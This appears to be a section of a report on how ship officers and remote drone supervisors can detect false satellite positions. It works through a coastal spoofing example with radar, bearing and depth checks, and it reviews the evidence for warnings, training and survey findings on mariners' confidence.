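Guidance from INTERTANKO and the UK Hydrographic Office (2025) recommends largely the same checks. A hypothetical example shows how they work. A ship is heading north on a route 5 kilometres west of a straight coast. False signals have slowly moved its displayed position west, and the autopilot has steered east to compensate. The chart shows the ship on its route, but the ship is actually 4 kilometres from the coast, directly west of a lighthouse.

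| Check | Expected from the GNSS position | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Radar distance to the lighthouse | 5 km | 4 km |
| Compass bearing of the lighthouse | 90° | 90° |
| Compass bearing of a chimney 4 km north of it | 51° | 45° |
| Depth of water | 60 m | 35 m |
| Dead reckoning over the last hour | On the route | 1 km east of the route |

The officer starts with the radar. If the radar image is overlaid on the electronic chart, the echo of the coast appears a kilometre out to sea from the charted coastline. INTERTANKO considers this overlay one of the best ways to detect interference when the coast is in radar range. The overlay needs a correct heading as well as a position, so the officer should also read the distance to the lighthouse directly from the radar, a measurement that needs neither.

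The officer then takes visual bearings. The lighthouse is due east of both the true position and the false one, so its bearing is the same from either. The chimney's bearing differs by 6 degrees from the one expected at the false position, and the lines drawn from the two landmarks cross at the ship's true position. An officer who took only the lighthouse bearing would wrongly conclude that the satellite position was correct.

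The officer then compares the echo sounder's reading with the charted depth, allowing for the tide and for how far below the surface the sounder sits. A 25-metre difference is strong evidence here because the seabed slopes. Over a flat seabed, the depth would be the same at both positions.

Dead reckoning is the weakest of the four checks in this case. At 12 knots the ship travels about 22 kilometres in an hour, and a current of about half a knot would move it a kilometre sideways in that time. The officer cannot tell from dead reckoning alone whether a current or a false signal caused the discrepancy. The heading may also be slightly wrong, because some ships' gyrocompasses use satellite data for small corrections. A contributor to the forum thread recalls that losing these corrections typically causes an error of less than 2 degrees. An error of 2 degrees would shift the estimated position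 by nearly 800 metres over 22 kilometres.

The radar distance, the crossed bearings and the depth all fit one position and the satellite reading does not, so the officer stops using the satellite receiver. INTERTANKO advises switching manually to a second position source, because interference may not affect every receiver, and then checking that source by other means. If the second source is also false, the crew sets the chart to dead reckoning and corrects it with new bearings and distances. The crew must also stop the autopilot from following the satellite position, or the ship will keep moving towards the shore.

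If the ship's position is still unclear after the checks, both guides advise seeking more sea room and, if necessary, stopping the ship. The UK Hydrographic Office adds that vessels that use GNSS to hold position should stop operations and move to safety. When the signal returns, the crew has to repeat the checks before relying on it again, and also check the ship's clocks. Survey respondents reported that 20 percent of the time, their satellite receivers needed manual adjustment or a restart to recover fully.

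Checking takes time. A ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute, so five minutes of checking brings it almost 2 kilometres closer to any hazard ahead.

### What a remote drone supervisor can check

A drone supervisor has no window to look through, but most of the bridge checks have an equivalent.

| On the bridge | For a drone | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Radar distance | A ground radar, or a person on site | Nobody and nothing in range |
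| Visual bearings | Landmarks in the live video | Darkness, open water, falsified video |
| Depth | Height above the ground compared with a terrain map | Flat ground |
| Dead reckoning | Heading, airspeed and time since the last confirmed position | Wind, long flights |
| Stopping | Hovering | No sound measurement of speed over the ground |

The height check needs a sensor that measures the distance to the ground. If air pressure puts the drone 150 metres above sea level and the map shows it over a hill 100 metres high, the sensor should read 50 metres. A reading of 90 metres would mean the ground below is only 60 metres high, so the drone is probably somewhere else.

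Apart from the radar or the person on site, every source in the table reaches the supervisor through the drone's own link. These checks can expose a false satellite signal. They cannot expose malware that falsifies the video, height, heading and speed to match. In the notation of odds, what the supervisor sees multiplies the odds of an attack by

chance of this display during an attack / chance of this display on a normal flight

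If the attacker can make the two chances equal, the ratio is 1, and looking at the display does not change the odds. More skill, more time or a second supervisor cannot change them either, but a phone call to someone standing beside the pylon can.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Experiments on warnings and lighter workloads have had mixed results. In the Munich experiment, a vague warning seemed to help when it was true and to do about as much harm when it was false. A warning that names the conflicting sources, such as "satellite position 1 km west of radar position", was not tested but should work better, because it shows the officer what to check without specifying which source is wrong.

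In the institute's survey, 67 percent of respondents wanted a warning before they entered an area with interference, and 40 percent wanted an alarm system. INTERTANKO describes a system being tested in the Baltic that measures a ship's distance from shore transmitters and compares the result with GNSS. Coastal stations could then warn ships that the satellite signal is false. The system's main advantage is that it gives the crew a new source of evidence as well as an alert.

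In the Duke experiment, supervising fewer drones did not measurably improve people's judgements about attacks. It may still make them more likely to check without a prompt, but the experiment did not measure that. On ships, extra people can take over steering and alarms, but following the guidance to strengthen the bridge team requires rested people to be available.

The case for displays that show where data comes from is indirect. The Portuguese crews already knew which system depended on satellites, so a label beside the reading might help more than more training would. Removing the dependency would be better still, because nobody would have to read a label. In the survey, 35 percent of respondents wanted the ability to isolate GNSS from their other digital systems.

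The evidence on training only partly supports the recommendations. INTERTANKO recommends regular drills and a one-page procedure. It has also proposed that the international standards for seafarers include a new competence in navigating with unreliable GNSS, which candidates would demonstrate on a training ship and in a simulator. But Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both positions can be partly right, because practice can plausibly make an officer faster at taking bearings once something seems wrong, as the two recently trained Portuguese teams suggest, without making the officer more likely to become suspicious in the first place.

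Most drills would not reveal this difference, because the crew knows in advance that GNSS will fail. A trainer could instead introduce a false position without warning during an exercise on something else, and record how long the crew takes to make its first independent check.

More time to decide should help only if the operator has something useful to check. The Duke experiment did not vary the time allowed, so it cannot show whether this is true. A ship 3 kilometres from a shoal would reach it in about eight minutes at 12 knots and sixteen at 6 knots, so slowing down is an easy way to gain time. A drone can hover until its battery runs low, but an airliner can gain time only by abandoning the landing.

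### How confident mariners are

In the Royal Institute of Navigation's survey, 20 percent of respondents were not confident that their systems could easily detect jamming, 27 percent were not confident about spoofing, and 36 percent were not confident about false AIS reports. Shipping Telegraph gives these figures for 271 respondents, 57 percent of them captains or masters. The institute mentions over 100 experts and 300 captains in its own announcement, about twice as many captains, so the two descriptions probably count different groups.

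The respondents do not represent mariners in general. The institute aimed the survey at people who had experienced interference, according to GPS World, and 61 percent of those who answered worked on tankers.

Their confidence is also a poor measure of how well they would detect an attack. A mariner whose ship appears at an airport learns that spoofing is easy to spot, but may never discover a 300-metre position error that lasted an hour. People who have missed subtle attacks therefore have no reason to lose confidence. Measuring their ability requires introducing a known error and timing the response, as Castro did with the Portuguese teams.

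### An extra check or a last resort

INTERTANKO considers navigating without satellites a critical skill that is disappearing, and wants experienced captains to pass it on. On this view, people can do things that automation can't, such as looking out of the window, remembering that the ship is near a conflict, noticing that an order makes no sense, or calling someone.

Ivana-Maria Carionni-Burnett, a ship's captain who chairs the institute's Maritime Navigation Group, is more doubtful. In the announcement that RNT Foundation reproduces, she argues that traditional navigation cannot overcome the problem when GNSS receivers are "baked in" to a ship's critical systems. A contributor to the forum thread similarly complains that the problem arose at a higher level and that training on board will not fix it. On this view, asking the crew to catch the error shifts responsibility to the people with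 the least time and information.

The disagreement is mostly about conditions. A bridge team can check the displays effectively if the ship is near the coast in clear weather, the radar works without GNSS, and there are a few minutes to spare. It cannot do so in fog when the radar and speed log both use satellite data.

The size of the error also matters, because people can prevent an accident only if they notice the error before it uses up the safety margin. If a ship passes a shoal at a distance of 1 kilometre, a crew that can detect errors of 200 metres can notice one well before it puts the ship on the shoal. But if a drone inspects a pylon from 10 metres away and its supervisor can place its video on the map only to within 20 metres, the drone could hit the pylon before the map looked wrong, however alert the supervisor was. The drone therefore needs an onboard sensor that measures the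 distance to the pylon directly.
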